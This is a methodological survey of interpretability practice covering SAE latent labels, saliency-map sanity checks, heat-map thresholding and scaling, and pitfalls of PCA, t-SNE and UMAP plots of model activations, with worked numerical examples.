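Sometimes a second latent fires on part of the concept in place of the first. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in Gemma-2-9B that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has a separate latent. Each latent has a sensible label, so a reader would have to compare their two pages to notice the gap.

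Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to measure how often this happens. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a latent, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the latent, so a bad label could not lower the result.

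The team sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about one million for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and 2,061 remained after filtering. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Across all the latents, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

To check whether the failures were due to poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini, the team showed human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a highly interpretable latent, mixed with real examples and texts written for other latents. The judges did not know which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. The failures therefore seem to be mostly due to the latents.

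The count of 82 is less certain because ten texts give only a rough estimate of each latent's sensitivity. If each text were an independent trial, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would still score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 worst latents are stronger evidence.

The filters may also have made the latents look better or worse than the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues dropped latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and latents that often failed to fire when the team shortened the latents' examples to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries. The remaining latents fire relatively often and depend less on long contexts.

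Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Specialized latents may be part of the reason. When a dictionary has separate latents for mathematics and algebra, training can reduce activity by letting only the algebra latent fire on algebra. The mathematics latent then has an exception that its page doesn't show.

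### Experts checking the labels

Readers of a feature page usually see the label before the evidence. The DECODE study, from November 2026, gives a limited view of how this order affects experts. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each spent about two hours checking latents from a dictionary of 16,384. For each latent, they could see 20 examples from four activation levels, three descriptions by different language models, and the phrases on which the descriptions agreed.

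One expert tended to read the agreed phrases before the examples. For one latent, the phrase was "missing". The expert found few examples that matched this idea and rejected the descriptions. On a second look, the expert saw that the examples expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the descriptions. The same happened with two other latents. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them.

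Psychologists call this anchoring, where a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and the study did not randomize the reading order. The experts also took a second look only at latents whose descriptions they had rejected, so reversals could not reveal the more worrying case of a bad description they had accepted too easily.

The experts' verdicts on the dictionary were similar. Depending on the expert, the descriptions fitted 45% to 51% of the latents, and the examples for another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern to describe. The descriptions missed a pattern in another 5% to 9%. These figures are rough because each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 latents, and a classifier trained on the expert's judgements predicted the rest.

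Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with separate labels for 233 latents, which one of them had assigned with a language model's help. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight. The experts' own verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifiers' scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

The clearest result is that a method relying on automatic scores identified only 10% of the latents with no coherent pattern and passed 58% of them as well explained. The three expert sessions, including the classifiers' verdicts, identified between 67% and 87%. The reference labels are one person's reading and may be wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that good scores can't replace looking at examples from the whole activation range.

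### Choosing better examples

The simplest improvement is to show examples from every level of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. This seems a sensible compromise, since the strongest examples keep the main pattern visible and the others show whether it holds at lower activations. A page should also label each example with its level, so that readers don't mistake a weak activation for a typical one.

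Testing a label also requires texts that do not activate the latent, and random texts are usually too easy. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a riverbank, but its label is "the word bank". Hardly any random text contains the word, so the label would score very well even though it is wrong about every financial bank. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, has called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

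Near misses are a harder test. A researcher can find them by collecting texts that activate latents with similar directions but don't activate the latent under study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 such texts per latent, alongside 50 random ones. To measure sensitivity, the researcher must instead collect new texts that fit the label and count how many activate the latent.

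Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommended using several collections of text. OpenAI similarly warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. If a label changes between collections, the researcher should find a description that covers them all or say which collection the label applies to. Differences between collections are not always errors, since a latent for programming syntax will look different in a collection without code.

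Scoring also needs to be repeated on different draws of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two language models, using four collections and repeated random draws of examples. In the smaller model, the average accuracy-type score for recognizing active texts stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the collections. The ranking of individual latents was much less stable. On three of the four kinds of score they tested, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as two random sets of ten would. A figure of the "most interpretable" latents from a single draw therefore mostly shows latents that scored well by chance.

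Finally, researchers can repeat the blind test from the BERT study. They mix example lists for real latents with lists for random directions and ask people to look for patterns without knowing which lists are which. The random directions should fire as often as the latents, and people should see the examples before any suggested label so that the label doesn't anchor them. If they find a pattern in 18 of 20 latents and 16 of 20 random directions, the difference could easily be chance. To reliably detect a true difference between 95% and 80%, the test would need roughly 75 lists of each kind. Because both kinds of list come from the trained network, even a clear difference wouldn't show whether people would find patterns just as often in latents from a network with random weights.

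## Heat maps: cutoffs, clipping and colour scales

Attribution maps and activation heat maps start as grids of numbers, and each step in turning those numbers into colours can discard something the reader needs, such as a score's sign or size. One common procedure comes from SmoothGrad, which averages the attribution maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) lists the procedure's steps: take the absolute value of every score, add up the three colour channels, cap the largest values at the 99th percentile and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Many figures also blur the map, hide everything below a cutoff and lay the colours over the original image.

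### What each rendering step can hide

A pixel's score is positive if it raised the network's output and negative if it lowered it. If a map shows only absolute values, +0.9 and −0.9 get the same colour, so a map for "dog" could highlight both the dog and a nearby cat that counted against the answer. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* that combining the colour channels can also change a map's meaning. For example, a pixel might score +0.5 in the red channel, −0.5 in the green and 0 in the blue. Averaging these scores gives zero and leaves the pixel blank, but taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5 and colours it.

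Smoothing spreads a score over the neighbouring pixels. If one pixel scores 0.9 and the rest of the map is zero, averaging over blocks of three by three pixels leaves nine pixels at 0.1. Rescaling then gives all nine the darkest colour, so the map shows a patch where only one pixel had a score. Maps from a network's late layers are coarse even without smoothing. When software stretches a 7 by 7 grid over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers 1,024 pixels.

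Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes the difference between strong and weak maps. Scores of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and so do scores of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured the effect with a network that had learned to recognize small tags added to photographs. The team mapped where the network detected each tag, using 200 images without it. When each map had its own scale from 0 to 1, the average value was 0.44 for one tag and 0.27 for another. With limits fixed in advance from example images, the averages were 0.003 and 0.001. Both kinds of scaling located the tag about equally well in images that contained it, so checking only those images would not have revealed the problem.

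Many programs also rescale each map so that its minimum becomes 0. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that one unusually low value can then make almost the entire image light up. Suppose an object scores 1 and its background 0.2. If a single pixel scores −4, rescaling raises the background to (0.2 + 4) / (1 + 4), or 0.84.

Clipping limits the influence of outliers, but it can erase a real peak. In a map of 10,000 pixels where 50 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the 99th percentile is 0.05. Clipping the scores at that value gives every pixel the same colour.

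A percentage cutoff highlights the same area regardless of the signal. The top 10% of a 224 by 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, even if the map is pure noise. Smoothing then turns the noise into neat patches. The selective p-values described earlier are one way to test such a patch.

The photograph under the colours makes a heat map look more precise than it is, as the anatomical scan does in fMRI. The map also shows which area mattered, but not what about that area mattered. *Visual-TCAV* tested this with GPT-5 as the reader. GPT-5 was given maps for pictures of a taxi or a cucumber with a tag attached and had to decide whether the object or the tag had mattered more to the network. It was right 72% of the time with one standard type of map and 66% with another, compared with 50% for guessing, though people might do better or worse.

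The simplest way to fix the scaling problem is to use one scale for a whole set of maps. Tětková and colleagues divide every map by the 99th percentile of all the scores in the set, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes both its lower and upper limits from the whole set. A map that peaks at 0.01 then looks almost blank beside one that peaks at 0.9. If readers also need to see where the weak signal is, a second panel can show it on its own scale, as long as the figure prints both scales.

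A shared scale doesn't work across attribution methods, because their scores have different units. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark from August, therefore takes absolute values and rescales every map to between 0 and 1 before evaluating it. This is reasonable for comparing where the methods place importance, but it discards the sign and overall strength of the scores.

### The 2018 sanity checks

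In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

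The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change in each pixel, passed the test because its maps were very different after randomization. So did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

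Two more methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradients as the image fades in from a baseline, usually black. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after many layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original, but the ranking by signed score stopped resembling it almost immediately.

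Four invented pixels show how this can happen with gradient × input:

| Brightness | Gradient, trained | Score, trained | Gradient, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two sets of scores have opposite signs, but after we take absolute values and divide by the maximum, the trained network's map is 0, 0, 1, 0.33 and the random network's is 0, 0, 1, 0.25. Both maps mostly show the input. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues against multiplying by the input for a related reason, that it artificially enhances the picture.

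### The dispute over signs, tasks and noise

In an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by their absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods…* (2018). They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly zero in any network. Two otherwise unrelated maps that share zeros in 80% of their pixels have a rank correlation of about 0.98, so the high correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported were not evidence that the method was insensitive to the network's parameters.

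The correlation fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two copies of an image multiplied by different sets of random numbers. The scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. They found that this sum approached zero as the network became random, but rescaling each picture separately had hidden the change.

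The final paper reported both signed and absolute comparisons, and the two sides agree on these facts. Integrated gradients depends on the learned weights, but a reader who sees only an absolute-value map may not be able to tell.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the task used in earlier sanity checks. If an image contains one centred object, a random network's map may highlight that object because nothing else is there, and the correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. So they built images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for a random one. This suggests that guided backpropagation's earlier failure was partly due to the images, although the evidence consists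 of example maps.

The similarity measure can also favour the wrong methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of independent random noise gets nearly the best possible score on a widely used measure, because it doesn't resemble any other map. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass the sanity check. The team also covered the most highlighted parts of each image with blurred patches and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of the sanity-check result.

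Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing the later layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. Strong activations from the earlier layers tend to dominate even when multiplied by random weights. If one group of activations is ten times as large as another group of equal size, the smaller group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomizing a skipped layer may barely change the output, in which case an accurate map should barely change either. The team concluded that the sanity check can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

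### What recent checks have found

Researchers still run the test, and the results still depend on the details. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomizing the final classifier reduced the correlation between the original and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75. It was 0.81 after the next block of layers was randomized, then fell to between 0.20 and 0.32. The team concluded that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. Adebayo and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), their randomized maps still looked like the output of a noisy edge detector.

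The choice of similarity measure can change whether an attribution map appears to pass a randomization test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image network that produces its own attribution maps. After randomization, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high for maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. For instance, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.99, although their peaks are in different places.

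Absolute values also remain common. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses them in its rank comparison because signs may mean different things in the original and randomized maps. How researchers draw the random weights matters too, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) noted.

Passing these checks is now a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) gives a possible example. Randomizing layers changed its maps moderately to strongly, but scrambling the image's pixels barely changed most of the gradient-based maps.

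### How Network Dissection counted concept detectors

Cutoffs can also determine how many interpretable units a study reports. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the units in image networks that detect a recognizable concept. For each unit, they highlighted the 0.5% of image locations with the highest activations across a large collection of images. They then compared the highlighted area with the areas people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". The overlap score was the area that was both highlighted and labelled, divided by the total area that was highlighted, labelled or both. A unit counted as a detector if its best-matching concept scored above 0.04.

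These two cutoffs rule out some concepts in advance. If a concept covers 15% of all pixels, a unit whose highlighted locations all lie within it scores only 0.005 / 0.15, or 0.033. Roughly speaking, no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%.

The standard is lenient for other concepts. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes when just 7.7% of its highlighted area falls on the concept. That is about 15 times the share expected by chance, so the association is real, but 92% of the unit's strongest activations fall outside the concept. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the 0.04 cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than any single count.

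The method also ignores all but the strongest activations. In *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into several ranges and looked for a description of each. The descriptions often differed between ranges, and the weakest activations often had no specific meaning.

### The case against opaque thresholding

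Brain imaging has the most developed argument against hiding everything below a cutoff. In the Flanker example from the first section, a cluster that appeared only on the right had a weaker counterpart on the left. Taylor and colleagues also drew three other maps that would look identical to this one after opaque thresholding, but would each call for a different conclusion. In one, the left side responds in the opposite direction. In another, it doesn't respond at all, and in the third, patches that look like noise cover the whole slice.

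Opaque maps are also sensitive to small changes in the data. Taylor and colleagues analysed scans of 47 volunteers in a gambling task and then removed one volunteer at a time. At one step the number of clusters fell by 25%, and at another it rose by 18%. One cluster on the left side disappeared and then came back. With transparent thresholding the outlines changed just as much, but the colours underneath stayed nearly the same.

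Sensitivity to the cutoff distorts comparisons between studies. If two laboratories measure the same response and get statistics of 3.4 and 3.2, a cutoff of 3.3 leaves the region coloured on the first laboratory's map and blank on the second's. In a study where about 70 teams analysed the same scans, much of the apparent disagreement arose this way.

Thresholded maps can still be matched accurately, though. *Effects of thresholding on correlation-based image similarity metrics* (Sochat, Gorgolewski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a computer could match maps of the same task comparison, out of 47, from two separate groups of 46 people. Hiding values between −1 and 1 in one of the maps gave the highest accuracy, 98.4%. Comparing complete maps was less accurate, probably because values that close to zero were mostly noise. Even with a cutoff of 3, which left about a quarter of the brain,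 accuracy was at least 90%. These results came from comparing only the voxels that remained after thresholding. Filling the hidden voxels with zeros gave lower accuracy, which supports the argument that a hidden result should not count as no effect.

### Transparent thresholding for a layer-by-token map

Taylor and colleagues recommend showing the effect size as colour and using the test statistic for the cutoff and the opacity. The same recipe works for a grid of layers and tokens:

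1. For every cell, calculate an effect size and a test statistic.
2. Choose a cutoff that corrects for the number of cells.
3. Colour the cells by effect size, with a neutral colour at zero and one printed scale for all panels.
4. Draw cells that pass the cutoff at full opacity, with an outline.
5. Fade the others, with an opacity of (|statistic| / cutoff)².

Below the cutoff, a cell's opacity is the square of its ratio to the cutoff, so weak results fade quickly. A cell at 90% of the cutoff has an opacity of 81%, and one at half the cutoff has 25%.

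Suppose a researcher replaces a model's activations at one layer and token with those from a different prompt, and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The prompts share a template, so their tokens line up. With 26 layers and 20 tokens there are 520 cells, and a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a statistic of about 3.9 in either direction. Four of the cells in one token's column might look like this:

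| Layer | Change in probability (percentage points) | Statistic | Opaque figure | Opacity in transparent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1.0 | Hidden | 7% |
| 13 | −6 | −3.0 | Hidden | 59% |
| 14 | −9 | −4.2 | Shown | 100%, outlined |
| 15 | −8 | −3.8 | Hidden | 95% |

The opaque figure suggests that the model stores the answer in layer 14, but the transparent one shows a band from layer 13 to layer 15, with little difference between layers 14 and 15. The band rules out a confident claim about a single layer, though its three layers are not separate confirmations, since neighbouring layers have similar activations.

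### Whether weak results invite over-reading

The main objection to transparent thresholding is that readers will treat faint colours as findings. Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the same regions as before, and that a paper need not discuss every faint patch. They also scanned another dead salmon, because the original data had been lost, and mapped the results with this method. The faint colours formed a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy, which would give a reader reason to distrust any cluster that happened to pass the cutoff.

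These are good arguments, but they rest on examples rather than on a test of what readers conclude. Noise is also more likely to mislead in a large map. In the grid of 520 cells, pure noise would leave about three cells at more than half opacity, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. In a brain map with 50,000 voxels and a cutoff of p < 0.001, it would leave about 1,000 voxels at more than half opacity, and blurring would gather many of them into patches. Some of these patches would fall in places that fit a researcher's theory. A map of all the latents in a large dictionary would have the same problem.

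People over-read opaque figures in a different way, by assuming that nothing happened in the blank areas. That error is harder to correct because the figure omits the evidence against it. For large maps, a sensible compromise is to keep the transparency but make the fade steeper. Raising the ratio to the fourth power would cut the 1,000 voxels to about 280. A second panel with shuffled labels and the same colour scale would also help by showing readers how much faint colour can come from noise alone.

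## Two-dimensional maps of activations

A two-dimensional map shows each text or token as a dot, and readers assume that nearby dots have similar activations. One layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 activations per token, but the map keeps only two numbers for each dot. To get those two numbers, researchers may use the first two principal components (the directions of greatest variation), fit an axis to labels such as true and false, or run t-SNE or UMAP, two algorithms designed to keep close neighbours close. All of these methods can produce clusters or curves that the network did not learn.

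### Separated groups in pure noise

Suppose we draw 100 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, where every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We label 50 of them true and 50 false at random, then plot all 100 along the line that joins the two group means.

1. In each dimension, the mean of 50 points has a variance of 1/50, so the difference between the two means has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04.
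2. Over 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between the means is about 4,096 × 0.04 = 164, so the distance is about 12.8.
3. Along this line, the points within each group still have a standard deviation of about 1, so the groups stand about 13 standard deviations apart.

New points from the same source do not separate along the line. They were not used to choose it, so their average position along it is the same whatever their label. The original points separate because projecting them onto the line adds up chance differences between their two means, which are only about 0.2 in any one dimension, across all 4,096 dimensions.

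For n points in d dimensions, half with each label, the gap is about 2√(d/n) standard deviations. It falls to 4.0 with 1,000 points and to 1.3 with 10,000. Correlations between activations also shrink it. If the activations varied along only 100 directions, the gap for 100 points of noise would be about two standard deviations, which readers could still mistake for a real difference.

A real difference between the true and false points would barely change the plot. If they differed by three standard deviations along some unknown direction, the plotted gap would be about 13.1 instead of 12.8. The gap for new points would be only about 0.7, because 100 points are too few to find the right direction. A small gap on new points is therefore evidence against the fitted axis, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack the information.

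Biologists who compare bone shapes have had the same problem because they often have more measurements than specimens. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, drew three groups of 40 from a single distribution and plotted them along the principal components of the group means. The groups looked more distinct as the number of variables rose from 12 to 360. This fits the calculation above, which gives gaps of 0.8 standard deviations for 12 variables and 4.2 for 360. The effect was weaker but persisted when the variables were correlated like real bone measurements. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, proposed plotting specimens on axes fitted without them. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* adds a test of whether the groups differ at all.

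### True and false statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, plotted a Llama model's activations for true and false statements. Their horizontal axis is the direction of a probe trained to tell the two apart, and their vertical axis is the direction of greatest variance in what remains. At layer 25, four of their nine tasks gave these results:

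| Task | Variance along the truth axis | Variance in the whole plot | True and false dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% | 46.3% | Separate |
| Counting which of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 43.7% | Almost fully mixed |
| A sum with one operation | 1.0% | 33.6% | Separate |
| A sum with three operations | 0.5% | 28.7% | Mixed |

The share of variance a plot shows doesn't predict whether the groups separate. The counting plot shows more of the variance than the plot for one-operation sums, but nearly all of that variance lies along the vertical axis, which may be unrelated to truth.

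The main evidence is separate from the plots. On held-out statements, the probes for simple facts had nearly perfect AUROCs. A probe trained on 700 one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities, so it is unlikely to have fitted only noise in the sums. The counting probe reached 0.82, even though its dots look mixed. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, 0.82 would mean their means were about 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is easy to miss in a scatter plot.

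Testing on held-out statements of the same form is not enough, though. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" did almost perfectly on new sentences of that kind but ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a direction that tracks the truth of simple facts from the middle layers on, but not for one that tracks truth in every kind of statement.

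A single axis may also be too simple. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models. The two directions would span one dimension if they were exact opposites, but with the more reliable of the paper's two main probes, the effective number of dimensions was 1.93 out of a possible 2.

Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it would not separate the 100 noise points, but it can miss a real difference that accounts for little of the variance. In the plots from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, true and false answers form clear clusters on curated datasets but often overlap on more complex ones. The activations may still distinguish true answers from false ones where the plots overlap. *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots principal components at every layer for prompts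 about lying and sycophancy, but doesn't rely on these plots for its measurements, which it calculates from the full activations.

### Arcs and loops from random walks

Principal components can also turn ordered points, such as layers or training steps, into smooth curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves this for random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In thousands of dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. Every long random walk therefore has nearly the same shape.

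In a walk of n steps, the position at step t along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt / n)

The first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs of components give loops. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The arc shows only that each position is close to the one before, even though the plot shows 76% of the variance, which would reassure most readers.

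Maxwell Shinn showed that principal components of smooth or time-shifted recordings oscillate even when nothing in the data does (discussed in Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*). *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of time shifts. Suppose many neurons produce the same bump of activity, z(t), at slightly different times. A bump shifted by a small amount τ is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the bump's slope. The second component then resembles the slope, which rises and falls, and a reader might mistake it for a second signal.

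A language model's activations also move in steps from one layer to the next. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher who had mistaken the artifact for a real finding, describes layer-by-layer plots that people had read as showing two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers. A random walk produces both patterns. The weights of a network in training can trace similar curves. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* cites a 2016 conference paper whose author found loops that were hard to explain.

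Shuffling the order of the layers is a weak check because it destroys the smoothness, which makes almost any gradual change look special. A better comparison keeps each step's length but randomizes its direction. A curve that looks like these random ones neither supports nor rules out separate stages. A commenter on the blog post reports that, in a few systems, the arc's turning point lined up with the midpoint of a real development.

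### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that three language models represent numbers as a helix. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the first principal component of the activations rose roughly linearly as the number increased from 0 to 99, and the activations had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They modelled the activations for a number *a* as a weighted sum of *a* and of sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

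Smoothness could explain part of this. If the activations for 0 to 99 formed a random walk, the first component would also change steadily from 0 to 99, and the second would have a period of 100. But a random walk would not produce peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about long periods, and included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

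Kantamneni and Tegmark's most striking figure shows the numbers arranged in circles on the fitted sine and cosine axes. These circles are weak evidence, for the same reason that the separated groups in noise were. If each of the 100 numbers had random activations in 4,096 dimensions, axes fitted this way would still place them around a circle, with a scatter of about a tenth of its radius. In that case, numbers left out of the fit would land near the centre. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that left-out numbers instead continued the pattern, which is much better evidence than the circles.

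Interventions provide the best evidence. The team gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation of the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for an approximation using as many principal components as the helix has dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no meaningful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the number's activations entirely.

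On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix. The evidence is therefore strong for addition but doesn't fully explain how these models represent numbers.

### Clusters in t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE gives each point its own distance scale, so that every point has roughly the same number of close neighbours. A setting called perplexity controls that number. The algorithm then moves the dots around the plane until their neighbours match the original ones as well as possible. UMAP works in a broadly similar way. Neither algorithm tries to preserve the sizes of clusters or the distances between them.

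Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on data whose structure they knew:

- **Size:** Two clusters looked about equally large, although one was ten times as spread out as the other.
- **Distance:** Three clusters looked equally far apart at low perplexities, although one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed the distances well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried did.
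- **Noise:** 500 random points in 100 dimensions formed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2, but spread out evenly at 30.
- **Repeated runs:** A knotted loop came out as a circle in two of five runs at a perplexity of 2, and with false breaks in the other three. At 50, all five runs agreed.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that readers cannot always infer the strength of clustering from a t-SNE map. Points that are all nearly the same distance apart can appear as two clear clusters. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot place an extreme outlier far from all the other points, and finds that outliers often end up inside a cluster.

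Biologists disagree about whether such maps are useful. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared maps of cells with the original measurements of gene activity. On average, a cell kept fewer than about half of its 30 nearest neighbours in the map, and within small groups of cells the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew by a factor of 4 to 200. They also built a method that forces data into the shape of an elephant. On their two measures, it preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

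Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but objected to the measures. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours was more than 90% accurate in the t-SNE and UMAP maps, but less than 62% accurate in the elephant and in plots of two principal components. Most of the cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured the t-SNE and UMAP maps, but a simulation with known types led to the same conclusion.

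Lause and colleagues are right that the maps are not arbitrary. However, they also found that cell types looked much more separate in the maps than in the original data. They take this as a reason not to preserve the original distances, but the same result would appear if the maps exaggerated the clusters. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and should not be used for measurements. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data.

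An ordinary t-SNE or UMAP map has one advantage over an axis fitted to labels, because the algorithm never uses the labels. If true and false statements form separate islands, their activations probably do differ. The difference may still be in vocabulary, length or, as with BERT's text collections, the source of the text. The advantage disappears if the researcher uses supervised UMAP, which does use the labels, or tries settings until the labelled groups separate.

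### Checks for a scatter plot

| Check | How to do it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out points | Fit the axes on some of the data and plot the rest | Groups that separate only because the axis was fitted to them |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels, refit the axes and redraw the plot | How large a gap chance can produce |
| Share of variance | Print it beside each linear axis | How much of the variation the plot omits |
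| Seeds and settings | Redraw a t-SNE or UMAP map several times | Clusters that depend on one run or setting |
| Randomized network | Make the same plot with random weights | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture |

Testing on held-out points is the most important check for a fitted axis. These points should differ in topic and wording from the points used to fit it, as the negated sentences did. If there are too few labelled examples to hold any out, refitting the axis with shuffled labels is a good alternative. In the noise example, nearly every shuffle would again give a gap of about 13 standard deviations, so the original gap would not stand out.

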